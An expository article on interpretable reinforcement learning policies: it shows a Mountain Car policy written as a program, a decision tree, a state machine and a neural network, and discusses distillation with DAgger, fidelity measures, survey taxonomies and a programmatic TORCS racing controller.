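# Programs, State Machines and Decision Trees as Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Policies

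## One policy written four ways

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent tries actions, collects numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers have used this method to play board games and video games and to control robots. In most current systems, a neural network picks the actions through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers learned in training that mean very little to a human reader. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) listed this opacity among the reasons such agents were not yet ready for driving or medicine.

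One way to make an agent's policy understandable is to write it in a form people can read, such as a short program or a tree of yes-or-no questions. The agent acts by following that same program or tree, so anyone can read it to see why the agent turned left. A toy problem about a car in a valley illustrates all the ideas behind this approach.

### The car and its valley

Mountain Car goes back to Andrew Moore's PhD thesis of 1990. In the version that comes with Gymnasium, a library of test environments, a car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. At each time step the agent pushes left (−1), does nothing (0) or pushes right (+1). Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page gives the physics in two lines:

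```
velocity = velocity + 0.001 * push - 0.0025 * cos(3 * position)
position = position + velocity
```

The engine adds at most 0.001 to the car's velocity per step, while the slope can subtract up to 0.0025. Between positions of roughly −0.39 and 0.39, the slope's pull is stronger than the engine's push, and the flag is beyond that stretch, at 0.5. The car can't reach it by driving straight at it, so it has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed.

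Researchers describe a problem like this as a **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state), and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An **observation** is what the agent sees at each step. Here it is two numbers, position and velocity, which make up the whole state. In other problems, part of the state is hidden.

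The **reward** in Mountain Car is −1 for every step. The **return** is the total reward over an episode, which ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps, so a less negative return means a faster climb. The neural network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) averaged −154.05 over 100 episodes, or about 154 steps per episode. Many researchers discount the return, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.985, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 22% of its full value.

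A **policy** is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. A decent one for Mountain Car is simply to push in the direction of motion, so that each push adds speed and each swing carries the car higher. This rule is not optimal, though *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents it as the optimal solution, with a random action whenever the car stands still. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, confirmed on a variant with continuous pushes that the rule gets the car up the hill, but slightly longer formulas got it there in fewer steps.

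### Program, tree, machine, network

As an if-then program, the rule takes four lines:

```
if velocity >= 0:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

There is one test and there are two possible actions. The car starts with zero velocity, so the first push goes right.

As a decision tree, the rule has three nodes: a top node with the test "velocity ≥ 0" and two leaves below it, "push right" for yes and "push left" for no. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how to read any tree policy. The reader starts at the top, compares the observation with the test at each node, and follows the matching branches to an action. Because this tree has only one test, it differs from the program only in layout.

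A finite state machine adds memory. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) defines a state machine policy by a finite set of modes, an action function for each mode, a switching condition for each pair of modes, and a start and an end mode. The Mountain Car rule needs two working modes. The machine starts in mode R, where it pushes right, and switches to mode L when velocity drops below zero. In mode L it pushes left, and it switches back when velocity reaches zero or more. The end mode is unused here because the environment stops the episode.

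Strictly, this machine is a slightly different policy. As Inala and colleagues define it, the machine acts first and switches modes afterwards, so each time the car turns round, it gets one more push in the old direction. This does little harm, because a swing from one side to the other takes more than thirty steps. The memory is also unnecessary for this problem, since the velocity already contains everything the mode records. Modes are useful when the observation leaves out something the agent needs, or when a task has repeated phases.

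The fourth version is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units each, a size tested in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025). On Mountain Car, its two inputs are position and velocity. Each unit in the first layer multiplies them by its own two weights, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. The second layer does the same with the 16 results of the first. The three outputs are scores for left, nothing and right, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Counting weights and biases, the first layer has 2 × 16 + 16 = 48 parameters, the second has 16 × 16 + 16 = 272, and the output layer has 16 × 3 + 3 = 51, for a total of 371.

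| Form | What there is to read | Work for one action |
|---|---|---|
| If-then program | 1 test, 2 actions | 1 comparison |
| Decision tree | 3 nodes: 1 test, 2 leaves | 1 comparison |
| State machine | 2 working modes, 2 switching conditions, a start mode | look up the mode, 1 comparison |
| Neural network | 371 parameters | 336 multiplications, plus additions and a comparison of 3 scores |

Hein and colleagues measured the complexity of formulas and networks on one scale by adding up the variables, constants and operations in each, with heavier weights for harder operations such as division. The policy "push with the velocity" scores 1. Their own neural policy for Mountain Car, which had two hidden layers of ten units, would score 1581 if written as a formula.

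These counts measure the size of the written policy, which can be much larger than its rule requires. A person could write the push-with-motion rule into the 371-parameter network by hand, with only seven parameters set to non-zero values. Training doesn't produce so many zeros, because nothing in the reward favours them, and a reader has no quick way to tell whether 371 non-zero parameters express the same simple rule.

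### Slanted tests and small languages

A policy can also be short and still take some work to read. Kohler and colleagues print a Mountain Car policy that scores each of the three actions with a weighted sum of position and velocity plus a constant, nine numbers in all. The rule is hard to see in those numbers, but subtracting one score from another shows that the policy prefers left to right when velocity is below 0.044 × position + 0.013. At position −0.5, close to the valley floor, that threshold is about −0.009, so the policy is nearly the same as the handwritten rule, except that it also coasts when the car is already moving right at high speed.

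That test mixes two variables, which only some types of tree allow. In an **axis-aligned tree**, every test compares one variable with one threshold. On a chart of position against velocity, each test draws a line parallel to one of the axes. In an **oblique tree**, a test may compare a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. This takes some arithmetic, but a single test can draw a slanted line. An axis-aligned tree can only imitate that line with a staircase of small steps, each of which needs another test. Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, attribute the complicated shape of many ordinary trees to the one-variable restriction. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, use oblique trees and measure their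 complexity by depth.

For programs, the researcher makes the same choice by fixing a **domain-specific language** in advance. This is a small programming language that determines which programs the search can find, however long it runs. Inala and colleagues give a typical one for switching conditions. A condition is either "variable i is at most α", or "variable i is at least α", or two conditions joined by "and" or "or". The search chooses the variables, the thresholds and how to combine the conditions. This language can express "velocity ≥ 0 and position ≤ −0.3", but not the slanted test above, because it has no addition. Hein and colleagues allowed arithmetic, comparisons, "if" and a few other functions, so their search could find slanted tests but had many more candidates to consider.

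### Why gradient methods fail on programs

Much of the success of neural networks comes from gradient methods. For each of the 371 parameters, the training algorithm calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would raise the return, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. This relies on small changes in the parameters causing small changes in behaviour.

Ordinary gradient descent does not work on programs. If one word in the four-line program is changed so that it tests position instead of velocity, the car pushes left whenever it is left of position 0, which includes the whole valley floor, and it never gets out. No program lies halfway between the two, so there is no slope to follow from the bad one to the good one. The threshold is a number and can be changed gradually, but this hardly helps. Raising it from 0 to 0.001 changes the action only in states with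 a velocity between those two values, where it jumps from a full push right to a full push left. The gradient of the action with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) points out a further problem with larger trees, where changing a test near the top can send observations down different branches and so alter the whole policy at once.

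One way round this is to soften each yes-or-no test into a probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, which restores a usable gradient. Inala and colleagues report that softening alone is not enough for state machines, because training still gets stuck at settings that every small change makes worse, even though better ones exist. They attribute this to the machines' rigid structure and small number of parameters. Marton and colleagues keep the hard test whenever the tree acts but ignore the rounding step when they compute gradients, a trick known as a straight-through operator. On a continuous version of Mountain Car, their method learned a tree whose main rule is the familiar one of pushing left when velocity is negative and right when it is positive. How hard it pushes depends mostly on position. The tree scored 94, against 95 for a neural network. Hein and colleagues used no gradients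 for the policy. They bred a population of 100 formulas over 1,000 generations, scoring each by its return in a learned simulation of the car and recombining the best.

### Copying a network instead

A common alternative is **distillation**, which means training a neural policy (the teacher) first and then training a simpler policy (the student) to imitate it. The student learns from labelled examples instead of rewards, with each example pairing an observation with the teacher's action. Good methods for fitting trees and formulas to labelled examples have existed for decades.

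The simplest form is **behaviour cloning**. The teacher performs the task, and the student is fitted to a record of each observation and the action the teacher chose. Dhebar and colleagues, for instance, show 10,000 such pairs from a trained network's 92 successful Mountain Car runs.

The weakness is that the examples cover only the states the teacher visits, and a competent teacher visits a narrow set. Suppose the student pushes the wrong way for a few steps near a turning point. The car then leaves the turn more slowly than it ever did under the teacher, at a combination of position and velocity that isn't in the list. With no example to follow, the student may choose a wrong action, which takes it further from the states in the list and makes more errors likely.

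Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a student that errs with probability ε on the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over an episode of T steps. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes per episode is 0.2 without drift and 40 in the worst case with drift. Some problems reach this limit, though in many the number of mistakes will grow more slowly.

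Their remedy is **DAgger**, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Let the teacher act, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a first student to them.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
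5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the student that does best in a validation test.

The data now includes the states that the student's own mistakes lead to. If the student tends to leave turns too slowly, the next round contains slow turns, each labelled with the action the teacher would take to recover. Step 3 is tedious for a human teacher, but a neural network can label any state on request with little computation, so DAgger is well suited to distillation.

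Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can reduce the growth in mistakes from T² to roughly T if a single wrong action does only limited harm once the teacher takes over again. When the teacher cannot recover from a wrong action, the guarantee may be no better than the one for cloning.

They also tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track floating in space, which the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering. Cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps all looked alike and none showed the kart recovering from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The teacher always jumped from farther away, so the data had no examples of getting unstuck.

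Kohler and colleagues found the same ordering when they distilled networks into linear policies, trees and smaller networks. Policies trained with DAgger collected more reward than those trained by behavior cloning, both on classic control tasks such as Mountain Car and on simulated robots.

DAgger cannot make up for a student form that is too limited to represent the teacher's policy. In the drives that Dhebar and colleagues plotted, the network's three actions are mixed together over part of the position–velocity chart, and no short list of tests would separate them. Their student, a tree with two nonlinear tests, disagreed with the network in about 8.1% of states but still reached the flag in 99.8% of episodes. One of those tests divides 0.63 by the square of the rescaled position, so the rule is readable only in a loose sense.

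## When the form of a policy counts as its explanation

If the Mountain Car tree that Dhebar and colleagues distilled drives the car, its two tests are the actual reason for every push. If the network keeps driving and people consult the tree to explain the network's pushes, the tree gives the wrong answer in about one state in twelve, even though it reaches the flag almost every time when it drives. The tree is therefore certain to be a true account of the agent's behaviour only when it is driving.

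### Built in or added afterwards

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sorts the ways of understanding a model into two groups. In **model-based** interpretation, the researcher restricts the model to a form people can follow, so the model that acts is also the explanation. In **post hoc** interpretation, the researcher leaves the model opaque and applies a separate method to it after training. The result may be a heat map of the pixels that most affected a choice, or a simpler model fitted to the opaque model's outputs.

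They propose three tests for both groups. **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model fits the data. A policy picks actions instead of predicting labels, so the nearest counterpart is its return. **Descriptive accuracy** is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned. **Relevancy** is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. For example, an engineer who wants to adjust a controller needs its exact thresholds, while a passenger may only want to know why the car braked.

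Restricting a model's form makes descriptive accuracy high but can lower predictive accuracy, because the best model may not fit the form. A post hoc method can't lower predictive accuracy, since the model is already finished, but its description may be wrong. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend the model-based approach mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. One of their examples is a list of seven if-then statements that estimates stroke risk. It was learned from the records of 12,586 patients, and its accuracy is competitive with that of other methods.

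Another of their examples shows that a readable model can still be wrong. Researchers fitted a model with separately readable parts to data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because they received more aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have given them low priority. The researchers were able to see the problem because the model was readable.

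### How much a reader can follow

"Readable" can mean several things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides transparency into three kinds: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. It covers models that predict labels and sets reinforcement learning aside, but Glanois and colleagues apply the same terms to policies.

A model has **simulatability** if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this can mean two things for trees, because the whole tree may be far bigger than the path to any one answer. A complete tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but choosing an action takes only ten comparisons. A reader could trace any single action and still have little idea of what the policy does overall.

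Lipton concludes that no model is interpretable simply because of its type, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact network. Glanois and colleagues agree that a network with only a few hidden units may be simulatable when a huge tree is not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the same three kinds and caps the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

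**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. A test such as "velocity ≥ 0" meets this standard, but a test on an unnamed feature that another network has computed from an image does not, however short the tree is. The nonlinear test in Dhebar and colleagues' tree falls in between, because a reader can evaluate it with a calculator but would struggle to say what the result means.

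A form can also be a bad fit for the rule it has to express. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes separated by the line y = x. An axis-aligned tree breaks this line into a staircase of if-then rules that are about as informative to a person as network weights. An oblique tree needs only the test "y − x ≥ 0", so using a more complicated kind of test makes the policy easier to read in this case.

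**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Readable policies often lack it. A person can follow every line of a program found by genetic search without knowing why the search arrived at that program rather than another.

### Three roles for a readable policy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against separate explainers. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be equivalent to it and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If an explainer agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which explanations are wrong.

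Even when two models agree closely, they can base their answers on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race played a part in the fitted model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a tool that used only those two could have produced the same pattern. Similarly, if a robot only ever carries heavy loads on one side of a warehouse, a copy of its policy that tests the robot's position may match a network that responds to the load, but only while the heavy loads stay on that side.

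How far this argument reaches depends on what the readable policy is for, and there are three possibilities.

A researcher can train the readable policy directly, as Hein and colleagues did with their formulas, and use it to control the agent. The text people read is then the rule the agent follows, with no separate network to approximate. Its descriptive accuracy is therefore perfect, though it may still be too long for anyone to understand.

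A distilled policy can be a **replacement** for the network, acting in its place. Fidelity matters during training, because the distilled policy acquires the network's skill by imitating it. After the switch, a disagreement with the network may lower reward, or even raise it, but it doesn't make the policy's text a false account of the agent. Because the two can disagree, evidence about the network can't establish how the replacement will behave. Even if the network drove safely for a thousand hours, the replacement needs its own tests.

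A distilled policy can also be a **surrogate**, which people read while the network goes on acting. Any explanation it gives is then a claim about the network, and whether that claim is true depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the surrogate matches the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) says that such copies can reach reasonable performance and fidelity, but that the explanation is still the approximated model and not the original policy. It adds that a copy trained on the teacher's example runs may not hold up in novel situations. This weakness matters because people are most likely to want an explanation when something unusual has happened.

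Rudin's argument thus counts against surrogates, but not against replacements or directly trained policies. The concern with those is how much performance they lose because their form is restricted. Rudin holds that the loss is often negligible when the data are structured and the features meaningful, and reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. This evidence concerns predictions from tabular data. Controlling a car or a robot is a different kind of problem, and the loss there has to be measured case by case.

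### Two measures of fidelity

The most direct measure of fidelity is **action agreement**, the share of states in which the copy and the network choose the same action:

```
agreement = probability that copy(s) = network(s), for states s drawn from d
```

Here d is the distribution of states used for the comparison, and the result depends heavily on it. For a surrogate, the natural choice is the states the network visits. For a replacement, the states the copy visits matter more, because its mistakes can lead it to states the network never visited. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so the average distance between the two actions takes the place of agreement.

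The other measure is the **return gap**, the network's average return minus the copy's:

```
return gap = J(network) − J(copy)
```

A tree can succeed about as often as a network without choosing the same actions. Dhebar and colleagues' tree lost almost nothing in success rate, because many of its disagreements with the network made no difference to whether the car got up the hill. Such a tree could replace the network, but it may be a poor surrogate, because a surrogate has to describe how the network itself chooses actions.

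"Fidelity" also has another meaning. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall suggests that the explanation identified something that mattered. This score isn't comparable with an agreement percentage.

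Agreement percentages sound better than they are, because an episode has many steps. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network in 98% of steps, that errors are independent, and that an episode lasts 200 steps. The probability of a whole episode without a deviation is

```
0.98^200 ≈ 0.018
```

so there is about a 98% chance of at least one deviation, and the average is four per episode. For an even chance of a clean episode, the agreement per step would have to be about 99.65%, and for a 90% chance about 99.95%. Rudin uses the same arithmetic on the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 entries. With typing errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one.

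In practice, errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster in the kinds of state the copy represents badly. With an average agreement of 98%, the share of episodes without deviations could be zero, if every episode had exactly four, or 98%, if the copy were wrong throughout 2% of episodes and right throughout the rest. Reporting only the average leaves open which of these is closer to the truth.

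Average agreement also doesn't show whether the errors matter. For example, a driving network might keep to its lane for 197 steps and brake for a pedestrian in the other three. A surrogate with only lane-keeping rules would agree with the network on 98.5% of steps, but it would be wrong on the three braking steps, which are probably the only ones anyone would ask about.

One remedy is to weight states by how much depends on them. Milani and colleagues describe a formula from work on summarising an agent's behaviour:

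```
I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)
```

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. I(s) is close to zero if all actions lead to much the same return, and large if one of them leads to a crash. If I(s) is 0.1 in each of the 197 lane-keeping steps and 50 in each of the three braking steps, weighting by I(s) lowers the surrogate's agreement from 98.5% to about 12%. Some distillation methods use a similar weight when they choose training examples, so that the student trains mostly on states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

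The weights usually come from the network's estimates of Q, so a danger the network has failed to learn about gets a low weight.

### Where the surveys put these policies

Researchers who survey the field classify readable policies differently, so their counts and conclusions are hard to compare. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a quality of the model and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs on a trained model from outside. They ask separately whether the agent's inputs, its model of the environment and rewards, and its decision-making are interpretable.

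Milani and colleagues classify explanations by whether they explain a single action, the influence of training and the environment, or long-term behaviour. They put trees trained directly and trees copied from networks in the same broad category, "feature importance", because a reader can see which features led to an action. They put state machines extracted from recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, under "policy-level" explanations of long-term behaviour. Whether a readable copy of a network counts as an explanation of single actions or of long-term behaviour can therefore depend on whether the network had a memory.

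In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Qing, Liu and colleagues object that these categories overlap, because a policy written as a program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They prefer to sort methods by the part of the problem each one makes understandable: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task.

Cheng and colleagues sort explanations into four levels (feature, state, dataset and model). They place trees and extracted rules at the model level, which they describe as being about self-explainability. For decision trees, they cite one work that trains the tree directly and another that copies it from an opaque policy, so their scheme does not distinguish a tree that is the agent from one that describes it.

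Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, keeps that difference. Of more than 250 papers, the survey counts 88 that make the policy itself interpretable. In 54 of them the policy is "inherently understandable", and in 34 it is a surrogate model. They divide by form as follows:

| Form | Inherently understandable | Surrogate model |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical policy | 20 | – |
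| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph, including state machines | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |
| Total given in the survey | 54 | 34 |

The entries in the last column add up to 35, one more than the survey's total. Trees are the most common form, with 27 works compared with eight for programs. Hierarchical policies, which split a task into subtasks with a policy for each, make up much of the middle column, but only 12 of those 20 works were concerned with interpretability.

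Saulières uses "surrogate" for any readable policy that imitates an opaque one, including those that are then used to act. The term covers the programs of Kohler and colleagues, even though they collected rewards on their own in the experiments. The figure of 34 therefore does not show how many researchers meant to keep using the network to choose actions.

### Is a network a program too?

The 371-parameter Mountain Car network can be written as about a page of code that runs and reproduces the network exactly. If a policy's form can be its explanation, why doesn't this code explain the network?

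The page is too long to follow, but if that is the whole reply, programs are not special, because a short enough network would do just as well. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) rely less on length and compare types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them.

One question about a policy is how few inputs would have to change for the output to change. For a tree with yes-or-no inputs, a computer can check each leaf with a different output, count the tests on the path to it that the current input fails, and take the lowest count. The time this takes grows modestly with the size of the tree. For networks built from the same kind of units as the Mountain Car one, the question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Trees and networks differ in the same way on the question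 of whether certain inputs are enough to fix the output regardless of the others.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern worst cases, models with a single yes-or-no output, and a computer's effort, which may have little to do with a person's. Model size also matters. A tree needs 2^20 leaves, more than a million, to tell whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, while a network can do it with about 20 hidden units. A fast method applied to an enormous tree may therefore be no better than a slow one applied to a small network. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) stresses that some questions are hard even for trees. One is finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes a tree's output.

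The reply is partly right. A tree is easier to examine than a network of similar size, but calling a policy a program does not show that it has that advantage.

### What a full listing leaves out

Suppose the car in the valley is rolling left, away from the flag, and the program pushes it further left. The rule "velocity is below zero, so push left" completely explains how the program produced that action, but not why the action is useful. Climbing higher on the left will give the car more speed for the hill on the right. That reason depends on the slope, the engine and the reward, none of which appear in the program.

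Glanois and colleagues distinguish mechanistic understanding, which is about parts and causes, from functional understanding, which is about goals and purposes. A readable policy provides mechanistic understanding. A reader who knows the physics of the valley can work out the purpose of a four-line program, but this is much harder with a long program in an unfamiliar environment.

Other methods directly explain the purpose of an action. Milani and colleagues describe work that splits the reward into named parts, such as speed and safety, and learns a separate Q for each, so a person can see what an action gains and gives up. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) sample several actions from a network's policy in the current state, simulate where each one leads, and repeat this from every new state down to a fixed depth. They apply the method to traffic lights at a simulated junction,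 where a human operator decides whether to follow the agent's recommendation. The operator can compare the likely futures under the recommended signal and the runner-up.

Both methods were designed for networks, but people can also run a readable program forward in a simulator. So the program's lack of a stated purpose is a stronger reason to supplement it than to return to an opaque policy, which doesn't state its purpose either.

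People also tend to ask narrower questions than a full listing of the policy answers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* draws on philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences to argue that answers to why-questions should be contrastive, selective and socially interactive.

People want to know why the agent took one action rather than another, and they want only the one or two reasons that matter. A simplified copy of an opaque model is a risky source for such answers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that most methods of the time were at best reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole.

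When a decision tree is itself the policy, it can be used to explain exactly why it chose one action rather than another. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that a computer can quickly list every minimal set of inputs whose change could lead to a different output. The car, for example, pushed left rather than right because its velocity was below zero. But a person who asks "why not right?" can also mean to ask what would have gone wrong, and answering that requires a simulation of the kind Gozlan and Goldman use.

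### Tests that do no work

Selective explanations are harder to get from a tree. The obvious explanation of a tree's output is the path from the top to the leaf, and Izza and colleagues show that such paths often contain tests that don't affect the result.

Suppose a vehicle has to brake if any of ten sensors detects an obstacle. A decision tree checks the sensors one after another. If only the last one detects something, the path contains nine "clear" results and one "blocked" result, although the blocked sensor alone is enough to require braking. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree for an "any of m" rule has a path with m tests where one would be enough, whatever the order of the tests. A better learning algorithm can't remove these redundant tests, because they come from the tree form.

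Redundant tests are common in practice too. In trees that two learning tools built from a large collection of public datasets, an average of 32.1% of paths contained redundant tests for one tool, which was designed to produce interpretable trees, and 46.9% for the other. In a published tree from another method, which looks for the smallest accurate tree, one path tested five features when two were enough. These trees classify data rather than control agents, but the proof applies to any tree.

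*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that trees need explanations and should not serve as them, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls the interpretability of such models a misconception. That seems too strong. A path with redundant tests is still a true and sufficient explanation, but it is longer than necessary, and a reader may wrongly take every test on it as part of the reason. The redundancy is also easy to remove. A program drops one feature at a time from the path and checks whether a leaf with a different output becomes reachable. If none does, the feature is redundant. For the tool designed for interpretability, this took Izza and colleagues an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. The check is quick because every path in the tree is written out. Barceló and colleagues found the corresponding check on a network to be hard.

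In rule lists and if-then-else programs, the line that produced an action can also be an incomplete explanation of it. In the program "if there is an obstacle, brake; otherwise, if the light is green, go", the green light is not a sufficient reason to go, because an obstacle would have overridden it. As *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* points out, a correct explanation of one rule's output has to include whatever kept the earlier rules from applying.

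## A racing-car controller written as a program

The Mountain Car rule fits in four lines, but it only has to choose between two pushes. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) tried to produce a similarly readable policy for a racing car. They used TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) in its practice mode, which leaves out pit stops and other race strategy. At each step, the agent receives readings from 29 sensors and sets continuous values for steering and acceleration. Verma and colleagues trained a neural policy, searched for a short program that imitated it, and then let the program drive in its place. Because the program replaces the network, its driving performance matters most.

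### The language and the sketch

The policy language contains constants, variables, ordinary operations such as addition and comparison, and two commands for reading a sensor's history. `peek` fetches a single reading, such as the latest one or the one before it. `fold` combines a run of readings, for example by adding them up.

Very few of the programs in this language can drive a car. Verma and colleagues therefore narrow the search with a **sketch**, a restricted grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves the details open. Their sketch for TORCS is built around the **PID controller**, a standard device in engineering that keeps a measured quantity close to a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that it adds together:

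```
output = c1 * (target - reading)
       + c2 * (sum of the recent values of target - reading)
       + c3 * (previous reading - reading)
```

In cruise control, for example, the proportional term responds to the current error, so a car 10 km/h too slow gets twice as much throttle from it as a car 5 km/h too slow. The integral term responds to errors that persist, such as a small loss of speed on a long climb. In the TORCS sketch, it covers only the last five readings. The derivative term responds to changes in the error. If the car is already gaining speed quickly, this term reduces the throttle before the car overshoots the target.

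The sketch allows either one PID controller or several, with if-tests that choose between them. Each test compares a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings with zero, and tests can be joined with "and" or "or". The researchers chose PID control in advance, but the search has to find the sensors, targets, coefficients, tests and number of branches, with at most five nested ifs.

### A search guided by a network

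Because small edits to a program can change its reward erratically, the algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search, mostly uses an easier target, which is closeness to the network's actions. It works as follows:

1. Train a network by deep reinforcement learning, let it drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Find a pool of programs whose outputs are close to the network's on those readings. Run them all in the simulator and start from the one with the highest reward.
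3. Let the current program drive a lap, ask the network what it would have done at each point, and add the answers to the record.
4. Generate templates that resemble the current program by deleting some of its parts and regrowing them according to the sketch, with the numbers left blank. Shorter templates come first.
5. Fill in the numbers so that the total distance between the program's actions and the network's, summed over the whole record, is as small as possible.
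6. Run the best result in the simulator. If its reward is higher than the previous program's, return to step 3. Otherwise stop and keep the previous program.

Step 3 comes from DAgger. For step 5, Verma and colleagues mainly use Bayesian optimisation, which estimates statistically how the distance depends on the numbers and uses that estimate to choose which numbers to try next. The network's actions guide each round, but reward determines where the search starts and when it ends. If two programs have lap times within a second of each other, the algorithm chooses the one with fewer ifs.

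### Reading the accelerator program

Verma and colleagues trained on two tracks, CG-Speedway-1 and the more difficult Aalborg. In slightly simplified notation, this is the acceleration program for Aalborg:

```
if 0.001 - TrackPos > 0 and 0.001 + TrackPos > 0:
    accelerate = 3.97 * (0.44 - RPM)
               + 0.01 * (sum of 0.44 - RPM over the last five readings)
               + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
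else:
    accelerate = 3.97 * (0.40 - RPM)
               + 0.01 * (sum of 0.40 - RPM over the last five readings)
               + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's position across the track, with 0 at the centre line and −1 and 1 at the edges. The two comparisons in the first line are both true only when TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001. On a track ten metres wide, the car would have to be within half a centimetre of the centre line.

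RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The two branches have the same three coefficients, so the test changes only the target, which is 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 everywhere else.

Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. On the centre line, the proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.0794, the integral term is 0.01 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the derivative term is zero. The output is about +0.080, a light press on the accelerator. Off the centre line, every error has the opposite sign, so the output is about −0.080. TORCS clips accelerator values to between 0 and 1, so the car gets no throttle. The derivative term has a large coefficient and can easily outweigh the others. If the engine speed has just risen by 0.002, the derivative term subtracts about 0.098, enough to cancel the light press.

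The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and neither measures the track ahead, so a reader can tell that the car won't slow down before a bend. The reader can also question the program's test for whether the car is within half a centimetre of the centre line. Verma and colleagues don't say how often it is, but it is probably rare. If so, the car spends nearly the whole lap in the "else" branch, at a target of 0.40.

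The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller with a TrackPos target of 0 and proportional, integral and derivative coefficients of 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98. If the car stays 0.1 from the centre line, the program steers towards the centre at about 0.12, where 1 is full lock. Once the car is moving back by about 0.0024 per step, the derivative term cancels the other two and the wheels point straight ahead.

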